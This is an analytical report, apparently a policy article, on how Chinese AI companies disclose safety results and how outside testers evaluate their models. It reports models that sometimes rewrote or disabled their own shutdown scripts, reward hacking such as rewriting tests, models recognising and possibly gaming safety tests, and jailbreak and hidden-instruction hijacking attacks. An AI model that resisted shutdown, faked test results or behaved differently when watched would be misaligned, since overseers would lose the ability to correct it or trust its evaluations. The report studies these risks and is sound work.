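That last promise has a large exception. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. It should then share the details with trusted parties, including its own government. Z.ai could thus give sensitive test results only to Chinese officials, or OpenAI only to American officials, and argue that it had kept the promise.

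No official body enforces the Seoul commitments, so outside groups do most of the checking. Ten months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found major gaps in safety frameworks across the tier that includes Z.ai, Meta and xAI. All three had signed in Seoul. On this evidence, Z.ai kept its promises about as well as the weaker American signatories did.

Chinese companies made further pledges about the safety of AI agents in February 2026, but disclosure in this area remains patchy. For example, CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by trying to hijack it with malicious instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI reported that Z.ai had published no agent-security results of its own for comparison.

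### Tests without published results

Some of the 813 releases without a disclosure almost certainly went through safety tests, at least the mostly content-related ones that the CAC requires for public chatbots.

CAICT's work is a clearer example of testing that a count of model-specific results mostly misses. In July 2025 it released evaluations of fifteen models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". But most of the results were anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so readers usually couldn't tell whether a particular Qwen model was one of the two rated high risk. The count has to leave out anonymous scores because they can't be matched to models.

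Developers published safety results for 16 models only after launch. On launch day, these models looked the same as models that nobody had tested, and half of them still did about six weeks later. Some of the 813 models for which SemiAnalysis found no results may also have results still to come, particularly those released in the summer of 2026. Others may have results in a Chinese document that SemiAnalysis missed.

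For most of the rest, readers cannot tell from the count whether the company found a serious problem and kept quiet, found nothing worth reporting, or never looked. A company could settle the matter with little effort by publishing a list of the tests it ran and their dates, even without the scores.

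## What the companies have published and why

At the end of 2025, none of China's leading AI companies had published a safety framework of the kind the Seoul signatories had promised. DeepSeek published one on 3 December 2026. It covers open-weight releases as well as models that people use through DeepSeek's website or programming interface. The 12-page document is only a public summary of an internal framework, as Beijing News notes, so outsiders still can't read the full rules DeepSeek's staff are supposed to follow.

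### DeepSeek's risk policy

DeepSeek writes in its opening that a growing body of research suggests frontier models may already have the potential to cause "systemic" harm, according to National Business Daily's *DeepSeek Publishes AI Systemic Risk Management Policy* (2026). It concentrates on four risks:

- **Cyberattacks:** the model could carry out attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks:** it could make such weapons easier to design, obtain or use.
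- **Harmful manipulation:** it could persuade or deceive large populations or important decision-makers.
- **Loss of control:** the model could copy itself, seek power or resist changes to its goals.

The list does not include political content, the main subject of the filing tests. Manipulation is the closest item, since officials also worry about who influences public opinion.

Before a release, DeepSeek's testers have to establish what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The company illustrates why the second question matters by distinguishing a model that can deceive people but is not inclined to from one that is both able and inclined (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek Publishes AI Risk Management Policy*).

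The third question is harder to answer for open weights, which come without the filters on DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek therefore promises to leave those filters out when it tests any model it plans to release openly.

It then compares the model with other companies' models and gives it a level from L1 to L3. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that each risk area gets its own level, whatever the model's overall ranking.

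| Level | Ability in one risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards, a test without filters and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | Red-line analysis that finds a sufficient safety margin, an internal record of it and committee approval |

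The level determines how strictly DeepSeek examines a model, and a red line is a danger the company will not accept. Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology news site, reports that at L2 DeepSeek must also consider releasing the model in phases and should prefer safeguards that still work after people download the weights.

The approving body is a new ethics committee of at least seven people, with a chair and two vice-chairs. Members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

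### An invented model

Suppose DeepSeek has built a model called X and scores it from 0 to 100 in each risk area, with higher scores for more dangerous abilities. The numbers here are invented, and the real policy relies more on expert judgement than on fixed scores.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Model X | Level of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 85 | 78 | L2 |
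| Chemical and biological | 60 | 75 | 52 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 65 | 72 | 60 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 50 | 62 | 63 | L3 |

X is slightly ahead of the leading closed model at the abilities relevant to loss of control, such as getting around monitoring. An overall ranking would obscure this, because X averages 63, close to the strongest open-weight model's 61 and well below the closed model's 74.

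DeepSeek can't release a model's weights for some risks and withhold them for others, so the highest risk level determines whether it can release them. The company may publish X only if it finds and records a sufficient margin between the remaining loss-of-control risk and the red line. It must also meet the L2 conditions for cyberattacks.

If a model's risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to Phoenix's *DeepSeek Discloses AI Systemic Risk Management Policy* (2026). It might still offer the model on its own website, because it assesses that channel separately and can keep its filters in place there.

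Suppose a month later, before DeepSeek has decided, a competitor releases an open-weight model that scores 80 on cyberattacks. X then drops from L2 to L1 in that area, although X itself has not changed.

### The red lines

DeepSeek's red lines draw on version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory. The first version, from July 2025, used yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark intolerable risks. Under that version, a developer can deploy a model that crosses neither line, with routine monitoring. If the model crosses only the yellow line, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and limit deployment. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

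DeepSeek's policy has five kinds of red line across its four risk areas, according to Guancha, a Shanghai news site. Each red line depends on where people use the model, who might cause the harm and what the model enables them to do. For example, detailed laboratory advice might be acceptable from a monitored service for vetted hospitals but cross a red line if it came from a model whose weights a terrorist group could download.

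Unlike the levels, a red line should not change when a competitor releases a more dangerous model. But DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only at L2 or above, so in the example, X would no longer need one for cyberattacks once the competitor's model came out.

A reasonable argument for this is that if criminals can already download a better hacking tool, DeepSeek adds little danger by publishing a worse one. But if every developer reasons this way, the most reckless open release sets the standard for everyone. Several similar models may also be more dangerous than one, since each may have different weaknesses and attract different users. DeepSeek's assessors are supposed to record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one, which partly addresses this. Outsiders can't tell how much weight the assessors give to either.

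Few people are involved in this work. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines, and DeepSeek also commissioned it to test the V4-Pro model. Shanghai AI Laboratory's director chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. The overlap helps good ideas spread, but it also means that a risk the framework overlooks could be missed in both a company's policy and the outside test of its model. Concordia AI was evidently willing to embarrass its client, though, since the results it published in November included the finding that V4-Pro sometimes tried to rewrite its own shutdown script.

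### How much the policy binds DeepSeek

DeepSeek's own staff rate the model, judge the safety margin and keep the record, and most of the teams on the committee have other reasons to want a release. The company says its testers will be independent of the people who manage releases, which should help. But as ChinaTechNews observes, it has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. If DeepSeek released the weights of an L3 model, the public might learn that the company had found the margin sufficient without learning how it had measured the margin.

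One safeguard for open weights also looks weak. DeepSeek says its licences and terms of use will cover the harms it has identified, but it releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell them for almost any purpose. Even if the terms were stricter, someone planning a cyberattack would ignore them.

The most useful promise is about model cards, the documents that describe a model when it comes out. According to Zhidongxi, DeepSeek will publish one with every general-purpose model. The card will state which risks the company assessed, summarise the results, including those of outside tests, and explain the decision to release the model. If DeepSeek keeps this promise, which anyone can check when the next model comes out, each of these models will launch with safety results of its own, which almost none of the releases in the SemiAnalysis count had.

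It isn't clear whether the policy is still in force as written. On 4 December, Guancha noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and it published screenshots of the page with and without it. Users had already saved copies. Guancha gave no reason for the removal, which ChinaTechNews didn't mention in an article a day later. DeepSeek may have been correcting a mistake or responding to an official's objection. It may also have disliked the reaction, since some developers took the policy as a sign that the company would stop releasing open weights.

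### DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek published safety results before it had a policy. The technical paper it released with R1 in January 2025 had little about safety. *Nature* published a revised, peer-reviewed version that September. According to the journal's editorial *Bring Us Your LLMs* (2025), reviewers asked about missing safety information, such as how easily someone could turn the public weights into an unsafe model. DeepSeek then added a section on how it had evaluated R1's safety and how the model compared with its competitors.

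The researchers rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, roughly level with a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. R1 did better with DeepSeek's filter in front of it. The supplement covers public tests of harmful answers and bias, DeepSeek's own test questions, performance in many languages and attempts to get around the model's restrictions. It also explains how the filter uses keywords to flag suspicious conversations, which a second model then reviews. Anyone running R1 on their own computers can build a similar filter.

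This is a proper safety report, but DeepSeek published it eight months after releasing R1's weights. It mainly covers how R1 answers dangerous or biased questions, so readers can learn little from it about whether a model would evade shutdown if given tools and hours to work.

DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is more closely related to the problem of loss of control. Reward hacking is when a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to rewrite the tests. Concordia AI's newsletter of 15 October 2026 featured DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking in agents.

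Even a company that isn't worried about catastrophe has a commercial reason to stop its AI coding systems from faking results, because customers don't want to pay for one that does. The same behavior could be very dangerous in a more capable system, and when a company publishes a remedy, other developers can adopt it.

### Limits on hacking ability

Z.ai and Moonshot have both published results on dangerous hacking abilities and the steps they took to limit them, but their approaches differed.

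Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, starting with its security partners. This gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers can use the model. Restricting access only offers protection until a company publishes the weights.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This doubled the model's failure rate, but gave up about a sixth of the improvement over the previous Kimi model, which had scored 33%.

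An advantage of removing training material is that the effect remains after people download the weights, which Moonshot released in early November. But a skilled user can train the model on the missing material, and Moonshot did not publish an estimate of what that would cost.

Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced steps to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models. With MiniMax's restrictions on M4, that makes five of the nine leading developers. They may be reacting to real danger, to the October draft of the export rules or to each other. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after the draft, so it had probably chosen its training data earlier. It could still have expected the rules after the press reports in July.

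### ByteDance's new department

ByteDance has reportedly created a department for AI data and safety, at the same level as Douyin and Seed, the team that builds its models. TechNode reports that its head is Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive who oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming. The department grew out of a global data team from 2023.

The new department obtains and cleans training data, generates synthetic data, sets standards and evaluates quality for ByteDance's models. This work can make a model safer, especially if staff remove dangerous material. But the reported tasks don't include testing whether models could help with biological weapons or escape human control. The word "safety" in the department's name isn't evidence that ByteDance does such tests, though it may well do them there or elsewhere.

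### Share prospectuses

Z.ai and MiniMax had to publish prospectuses before they could sell shares in Hong Kong. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* describes these as a new way to see the companies' "AI safety narratives". "Narratives" is a sensible word, because a prospectus contains the company's own account of itself.

A Hong Kong prospectus has one advantage over a press release because the people responsible for it can face legal claims if untrue statements in it mislead investors. So if Z.ai describes in its prospectus how it manages safety, its directors have a strong reason to check that the description is accurate.

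Companies use the risk sections of a prospectus to warn investors about anything that might reduce the value of the shares, and a long list helps protect the company if something goes wrong. Z.ai's warning about the burden of complying with AI rules is typical. A prospectus might therefore include a lot about fines for harmful content and little about a model that evades shutdown. Because investors need to know about the business as a whole, a prospectus is also unlikely to include test scores for a particular model.

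### Who writes the frontier safety papers

Companies write only some of China's public research on frontier risk, and much of the best-known work comes from universities and state-backed laboratories. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University have each studied whether models copy themselves. A group at Peking University works on alignment, the problem of making models pursue the goals their developers intend. AI Safety in China #25 mentions new Chinese papers on deception by agents, weaknesses in how agents use tools, and automated ways to attack models to test them.

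Company researchers often appear as co-authors, as in the Alibaba paper on finding the parts of a model related to safety. These papers can't be clearly credited to either a company or a university. Concordia AI follows the field in its *State of AI Safety in China* reports and released the 2026 edition in July.

Academics have more reason to publish than companies do, since their careers depend on it. Open weights also help them a great deal, because a university team can download Qwen, test whether it deceives people, and publish the result without Alibaba's permission.

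Most of these universities and laboratories are public, so the Chinese state pays for much of the country's open research on frontier risk, including studies that make Chinese models look bad. This is some evidence that the state does not want silence on the whole subject.

But university researchers usually get a model after its release, when the developer can no longer take back the weights. They also don't see what went wrong during training, which tests the company ran beforehand, or whether managers overruled anyone, so only the developer can publish that information.

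### Three disclosures in one month

DeepSeek's publications in September 2025 give some idea of when a company publishes. At the start of the month, it released an explanation of how it trains its models, which included warnings about false answers and misuse. Chow noted in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the release came as Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry. DeepSeek gave users' "right to know" as one reason for the document. Later that month, *Nature* published the R1 paper with its new safety section.

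The South China Morning Post also reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. According to Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, nobody could find out what the evaluation covered or when it took place, and DeepSeek did not comment.

If the Post's sources were right, DeepSeek published ordinary safety results that reviewers had asked about and a general explanation that fitted official demands, but withheld an evaluation that nobody could make it publish. This is a rare case where a Chinese developer appears to have done frontier safety work and not published it, though one company's actions in one month can't establish a general pattern.

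### Reasons to publish

DeepSeek's *Nature* paper is the clearest evidence that scientific standing matters. The company wanted to publish in a leading journal, and it supplied the safety information that reviewers found missing. Peer review probably has the most influence on laboratories that see themselves as research groups. It doesn't affect most model releases, because they are never submitted to a journal.

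Foreign customers and regulators are another reason to publish, and DeepSeek's policy shows signs of their influence. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI concentrates on four "systemic risks" that match DeepSeek's four, except that the European list includes radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's definitions of manipulation and loss of control also closely resemble the European ones. The code provides for developers to publish summaries of their safety frameworks in some cases.

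The resemblance between DeepSeek's definitions and the European ones suggests that a foreign rule can affect what a Chinese company publishes, though DeepSeek may have borrowed good definitions without thinking about European regulators. MiniMax has a stronger commercial reason to consider foreign rules because it earns most of its revenue abroad.

So far, customers haven't had the same effect. Developers around the world adopted Chinese open-weight models when most of those models had no published safety results. People who download a model for free also have little bargaining power because they have no contract to withhold.

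Stock-exchange rules required Z.ai and MiniMax to each publish a prospectus before listing. The rules don't apply to DeepSeek or Moonshot, which have no listed shares.

Beijing's support for open-source AI also helps companies publish. The draft export rules exempt technology that is already public. Officials have also discussed loss of control openly, which makes it a safer subject for a company. But supporting open models doesn't mean supporting the publication of their failures. DeepSeek defended openness partly by arguing that it lets outsiders examine a model's behaviour, an argument that also fits its business and the government's policy.

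### Reasons to stay silent

The simplest reason companies publish little about safety is that Chinese law generally doesn't require them to publish their results. They submit their content tests to the CAC, and Framework 3.0 creates no duties. Many companies, in China and elsewhere, publish little unless they have to. The prospectuses support this explanation, because the same companies disclosed more when a stock market listing depended on it.

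Political caution also seems to play a part, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Digitimes reports that, according to experts, the authorities' vigilance about AI threats leads Chinese firms to be discreet, so as not to damage market confidence. One of the experts it cites, Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, contrasted this with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose published risk assessments also help them raise money.

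Companies have other political reasons to be careful about what they publish. In September 2026, a CAC official accused some countries of inventing test reports to smear other countries' models, so a company that reports its own model's failures could appear to be helping those countries. *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describes how policy swings between growth and control. A company can't take back a disclosure that seems harmless in one period but might be awkward in the next.

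None of this proves that an official has ever stopped a developer from publishing a frontier safety test. An official order to remove DeepSeek's policy would be important evidence, but nobody has shown that there was one.

Competition also discourages disclosure, but less for some companies than for others. Z.ai and Moonshot sell access to their models, so they could lose customers over a bad safety score, and a detailed account of how they fixed the problem could help a competitor. DeepSeek gives away weights and training methods that many companies would keep secret, so commercial secrecy is a less convincing explanation for its silence. Even so, safety disclosures can upset a company's users. Some developers reacted to DeepSeek's risk policy by worrying that open releases would end.

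Small teams limit how much a company can test, and so does the shortage of computing power that people at Chinese labs described to Graylin. DeepSeek's decision to hire Concordia AI fits this explanation, though DeepSeek may just have wanted a more credible result than its own. A shortage of computing power is a weak reason not to publish a test the company has already run, because writing up a table of scores takes few resources compared with running it.

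### Whether Chinese labs would publish safety research

Chinese developers already publish safety methods. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes a filter that others can copy, and the company has also published its work on reward hacking. Alibaba's researchers have published safety methods too. A useful method brings its authors credit and seldom embarrasses the company or the government. I expect companies to keep publishing such methods even if officials become stricter, except those with an obvious use in cyberattacks.

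Companies publish benchmark results less consistently. DeepSeek published R1's scores eight months late, and the great majority of Chinese releases have none. Companies are more willing to publish scores when they make the model look good or when a journal, stock exchange or customer asks for them. DeepSeek has promised a model card with every general-purpose release, which could change this quickly, particularly if Z.ai and Moonshot felt they had to match it.

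Chinese companies now publish their models' hacking scores, usually with an account of how they restricted the model. The rules on software flaws don't seem to forbid this. The companies publish much less about biological weapons and loss of control, where a high score attracts few customers and the company may have no remedy to announce. DeepSeek did allow Concordia AI to publish unflattering results on loss of control, so such findings may be most likely to come from outside testers.

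Companies would probably not publish most internal failures, such as a model that escaped during training or a release that went ahead despite testers' objections. The nearest example is MiniMax's admission that M4 could attack the company's own systems, which it made after strengthening them. Similarly, DeepSeek could present the problem of reward hacking along with its solution. A company cannot do this with a failure it has not yet fixed. If the failure seriously damaged a network, the company would have to tell officials, but generally not other developers who might be about to make the same mistake.

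## What outside tests of Chinese models show

When Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published no results on the model's hacking ability or its safeguards. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, downloaded the weights and tested both on its own servers, without needing permission from Z.ai or any Chinese official. Its report is dated 8 July, about three weeks after the release.

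Open weights therefore make up for some of what companies don't publish. Anyone with enough computing power can ask an open-weight model dangerous questions, give it tools and watch what it does, or retrain it to see how easily its refusals can be removed. But outsiders can learn little from the finished model about how the developer trained and tested it.

### American and British government tests

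For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's own benchmark results to check that it had set the model up properly. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Z.ai had placed its model between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a private programming test, whose questions can't have leaked into the training data, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

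The results on safeguards were mixed. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 thirty openly malicious requests for help with hacking. The model refused most of them, even when testers used the most effective of thirty public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). CAISI also gave it tools and up to 300 turns for each of ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It never refused these tasks, which suggests that an attacker could get help by leaving out the motive.

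GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biological questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but it answered more than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not measure whether its answers were correct, so the results don't show how much those answers would help someone make a weapon.

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking through hidden instructions. CAISI picked the best of 31 public attacks for each situation, and none succeeded. An automated system that devised new attacks had more success, though GLM-5.2 resisted it longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed models.

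CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with the filters that paying customers get, and the Chinese models' without any added filters, which is how the models come when downloaded. This comparison is fair for a company choosing between a subscription to Claude and its own copy of GLM-5.2, but less fair as a judgement of Z.ai's safety work, because Z.ai may have filters on its own service that CAISI didn't test.

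The British AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, has tested Moonshot's Kimi models. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and a few days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model gets a vulnerable version and the official fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Another test simulates a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into.

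| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws used to run any code on the target, out of 41 | No figure given | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Shen (2026) gives the 76% figure in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* and notes that the testers did not name the American models. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench two weeks earlier, so differences of two or three points on this test probably don't mean much.

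Kimi K3 was well behind, but it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was much easier to attack than a bank's network.

UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that open-weight models had become much better at hacking by December, though they trailed the best closed models by about as much as in July. The institute compared Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had been released to a restricted set of users in June. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts at attacking a small simulated company network, and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder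 version, where Mythos 5 narrowly failed, and neither model got through the hardest network. With so few attempts, a difference of one success could easily be chance. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42.

Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Moonshot's figures showed how much this lowered the model's score, while UK AISI's test gave an idea of how much ability remained. The model refused none of the tasks, and the testers didn't need a jailbreak. Readers who saw only Moonshot's announcement could have been too reassured.

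### How testers calculate a lag

Government testers often report how many months Chinese models are behind American ones. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. UK AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

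CAISI's method comes from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points ahead would solve it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1).

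This lets CAISI compare models that were given different tests, but it reduces a model's results to one number. CAISI's main scale drew on 15 benchmarks and 35 models, while the estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone and was much less certain. The number also doesn't measure safeguards, so a model could be eight months behind another in ability and still be more dangerous if it refuses nothing.

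### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers around the world. It is one of the few projects that run the same loss-of-control tests on Chinese and American models.

The platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score in each area, and a risk index that depends on both. As a simplified example, if the index were capability multiplied by the shortfall in safety, a model with 40% capability and 70% safety would score 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. A successor with 80% capability and 75% safety would score 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20, which is two thirds higher even though its safeguards are better. A rising risk index is therefore poor evidence that a company has become careless.

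*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarises Concordia AI's first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest index reached by any model had risen by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks.

Results varied among both Chinese and American companies. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in every area. For DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, cyber, biological and chemical risk peaked early and then declined. Biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan. The sharp increase in loss-of-control risk came from Grok, made by the American company xAI.

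Safeguards were weak across much of the industry. On one set of harmful biological questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20%. Concordia AI also tried 31 kinds of jailbreak, and only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

Concordia AI reported that by the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. This is plausible, since a developer can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens with a few thousand examples, but it is much harder to train a model not to interfere with its own monitoring during a task that takes hours. Concordia AI later found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro had stronger safety controls but would still sometimes disable shutdown software. This fits the same pattern but isn't independent confirmation, because the same organisation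 ran both sets of tests.

The stagnation may also partly reflect how Concordia AI measures loss of control. In the first report it used honesty as an early warning sign, because a model that lies might also misrepresent its abilities or intentions. But an honest model can still be hard to shut down. Only four models scored above 80 on the honesty test, and 30% scored below 50.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform in July 2026 and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase may come from the new version, since harder tasks or different scoring can change an index substantially even when the models stay the same. But capabilities had also grown very quickly, as the British hacking tests showed. The update covered the whole platform, so its findings are not specific to Chinese developers.

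### Shanghai AI Laboratory's comparisons

Shanghai AI Laboratory tests Chinese and Western models against the yellow and red lines in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. Its 2025 assessment covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between models. Some models crossed a yellow line, but none crossed a red one.

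"No red lines crossed" means that no model was dangerous by a definition the laboratory helped set. The finding also goes out of date quickly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updates the laboratory's assessment and gives the rapid pace of AI development as the reason for frequent re-evaluation.

PACEbench, a hacking test the laboratory built with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, shows how quickly such results become outdated. In late 2025, AI Safety in China reported that seven leading models had solved some simple tasks but did much worse on networks of several machines, and that none could get past real defences such as a web firewall. The researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat in real cyberattacks. About a year later, a model that anyone can download was completing attacks on UK AISI's simulated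 company networks. The tests are different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the earlier conclusion is no longer reliable.

### CAICT's anonymous scores

CAICT is the clearest case of state-linked testing, because it belongs to the industry ministry. In July 2025 it rated fifteen open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, two of them as high risk. It published the detailed results in November.

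CAICT tested whether the models would help with cyberattacks rather than how they handled political content. People without expertise got the models to write attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and in 9.5% of cases the code could do real harm without changes. Against more advanced attacks on their restrictions, the models refused less than 40% of the time. When testers asked them to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, they resisted 53.7% of the time. AI Safety in China quotes these figures without softening them, though CAICT, a state think tank, could easily have withheld them if it wanted to protect the industry.

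CAICT left out most of the names, however. ChinAI published the detailed scores of the two high-risk models, but both could have come from one of the three companies or from two different ones. Someone using one of the fifteen models knew only that it had roughly a one in seven chance of having been rated high risk.

When a test doesn't name the model, other researchers can't repeat it or check whether the next version fixed the problem, and the company doesn't lose customers over a bad score. Some figures are also hard to interpret. CAICT reported that one unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced 200% more harmful output under attack, which could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

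CAICT could have named these fifteen models without asking the companies, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, because anyone could download them. The usual defence of anonymity is that companies would stop taking part if CAICT named them. That is reasonable for closed models, which CAICT can test properly only with the company's help, but it is a weaker reason here. Naming the models would still have embarrassed companies that CAICT has to keep working with.

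For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, and would then issue certificates and publicise results. The benchmark now has five broad categories: models, development platforms, applications such as AI phones, security tools that use AI, and infrastructure. One test concerns how independently AI can write code. If CAICT names the companies that earn certificates, buyers will learn more than they did in 2025, but they still might not find out who failed or never registered.

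The wider range of products doesn't necessarily mean more work on frontier risk. The November 2025 report gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority because CAICT considered it very severe but unlikely in the near term. The report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse. CAICT observed that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

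CAICT's coding tests also show how easily foreigners can miss Chinese safety work. In 2025, ChinAI's *Abandoned?* reported that CAICT's benchmark seemed to be narrowing. The first version, in April 2024, included questions about models' desire for power, but the update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Jeff Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter and reads these documents in Chinese, later corrected this after finding the coding assessments. Two other Chinese safety benchmarks did seem to have lapsed. When Ding reviewed them, one had added no new models since January 2024 and the other had not changed since December 2023.

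### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests rely on the assumption that a model behaves much the same way when nobody is testing it, and that assumption is getting weaker. In June 2026 Neo Research, a safety-testing laboratory in Singapore, reported that models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu had gone within a few months from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American models. The researchers used fictional scenarios in which something threatens a model's goals or continued operation (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*).

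Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for this "evaluation awareness", GLM-5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 17%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%, so the problem is not limited to Chinese models. Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning. If that is right, the score will probably rise as DeepSeek's models improve.

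The Next Web describes the models as recognising tests and adjusting their answers. When a model recognises a test, the tester can no longer tell whether its good behaviour would continue outside the laboratory. Recognising a test doesn't prove that the model changes its behaviour because of it, however, and a model that says a scenario looks artificial may simply be right.

A good score on a loss-of-control test is much weaker evidence if the model often detects tests. A bad score is still fairly informative, although a model might misbehave because it treats the test as a story and plays a part in it. Success on a hacking test is affected less, since a model can't break into a network by pretending, but a low score could still mean that the model held back.

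Trends are also harder to interpret if models can tell when they are being tested. If a company's new model resists shutdown less often in tests than its old one, the company may have improved its training, or the new model may be better at recognizing the test. To distinguish between these explanations, testers would have to measure test awareness alongside safety, and most published results on Chinese models don't include that measurement.

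### The testers' interests

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and the United States is competing with China in AI. NIST's announcement of CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, began with how far the models lagged American ones and warned about national security. In a later test of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI (2025) also measured how many Chinese Communist Party talking points the model's answers agreed with. This may be useful to buyers, but it is unrelated to whether a model would help with a biological weapon.

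Political pressure has grown since. A joint report on Chinese models from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares them with Huawei's telecoms equipment and calls for an American alternative. It warns that their behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. That is true of any model, including American ones, and no test could refute it.

Even so, CAISI has published findings favorable to Chinese companies. It reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well, and that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was more cost-efficient than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Chinese researchers can repeat CAISI's public tests on the same weights, but not its private ones, which include the tests of biological and hacking safeguards, so the private results depend more on trust in CAISI.

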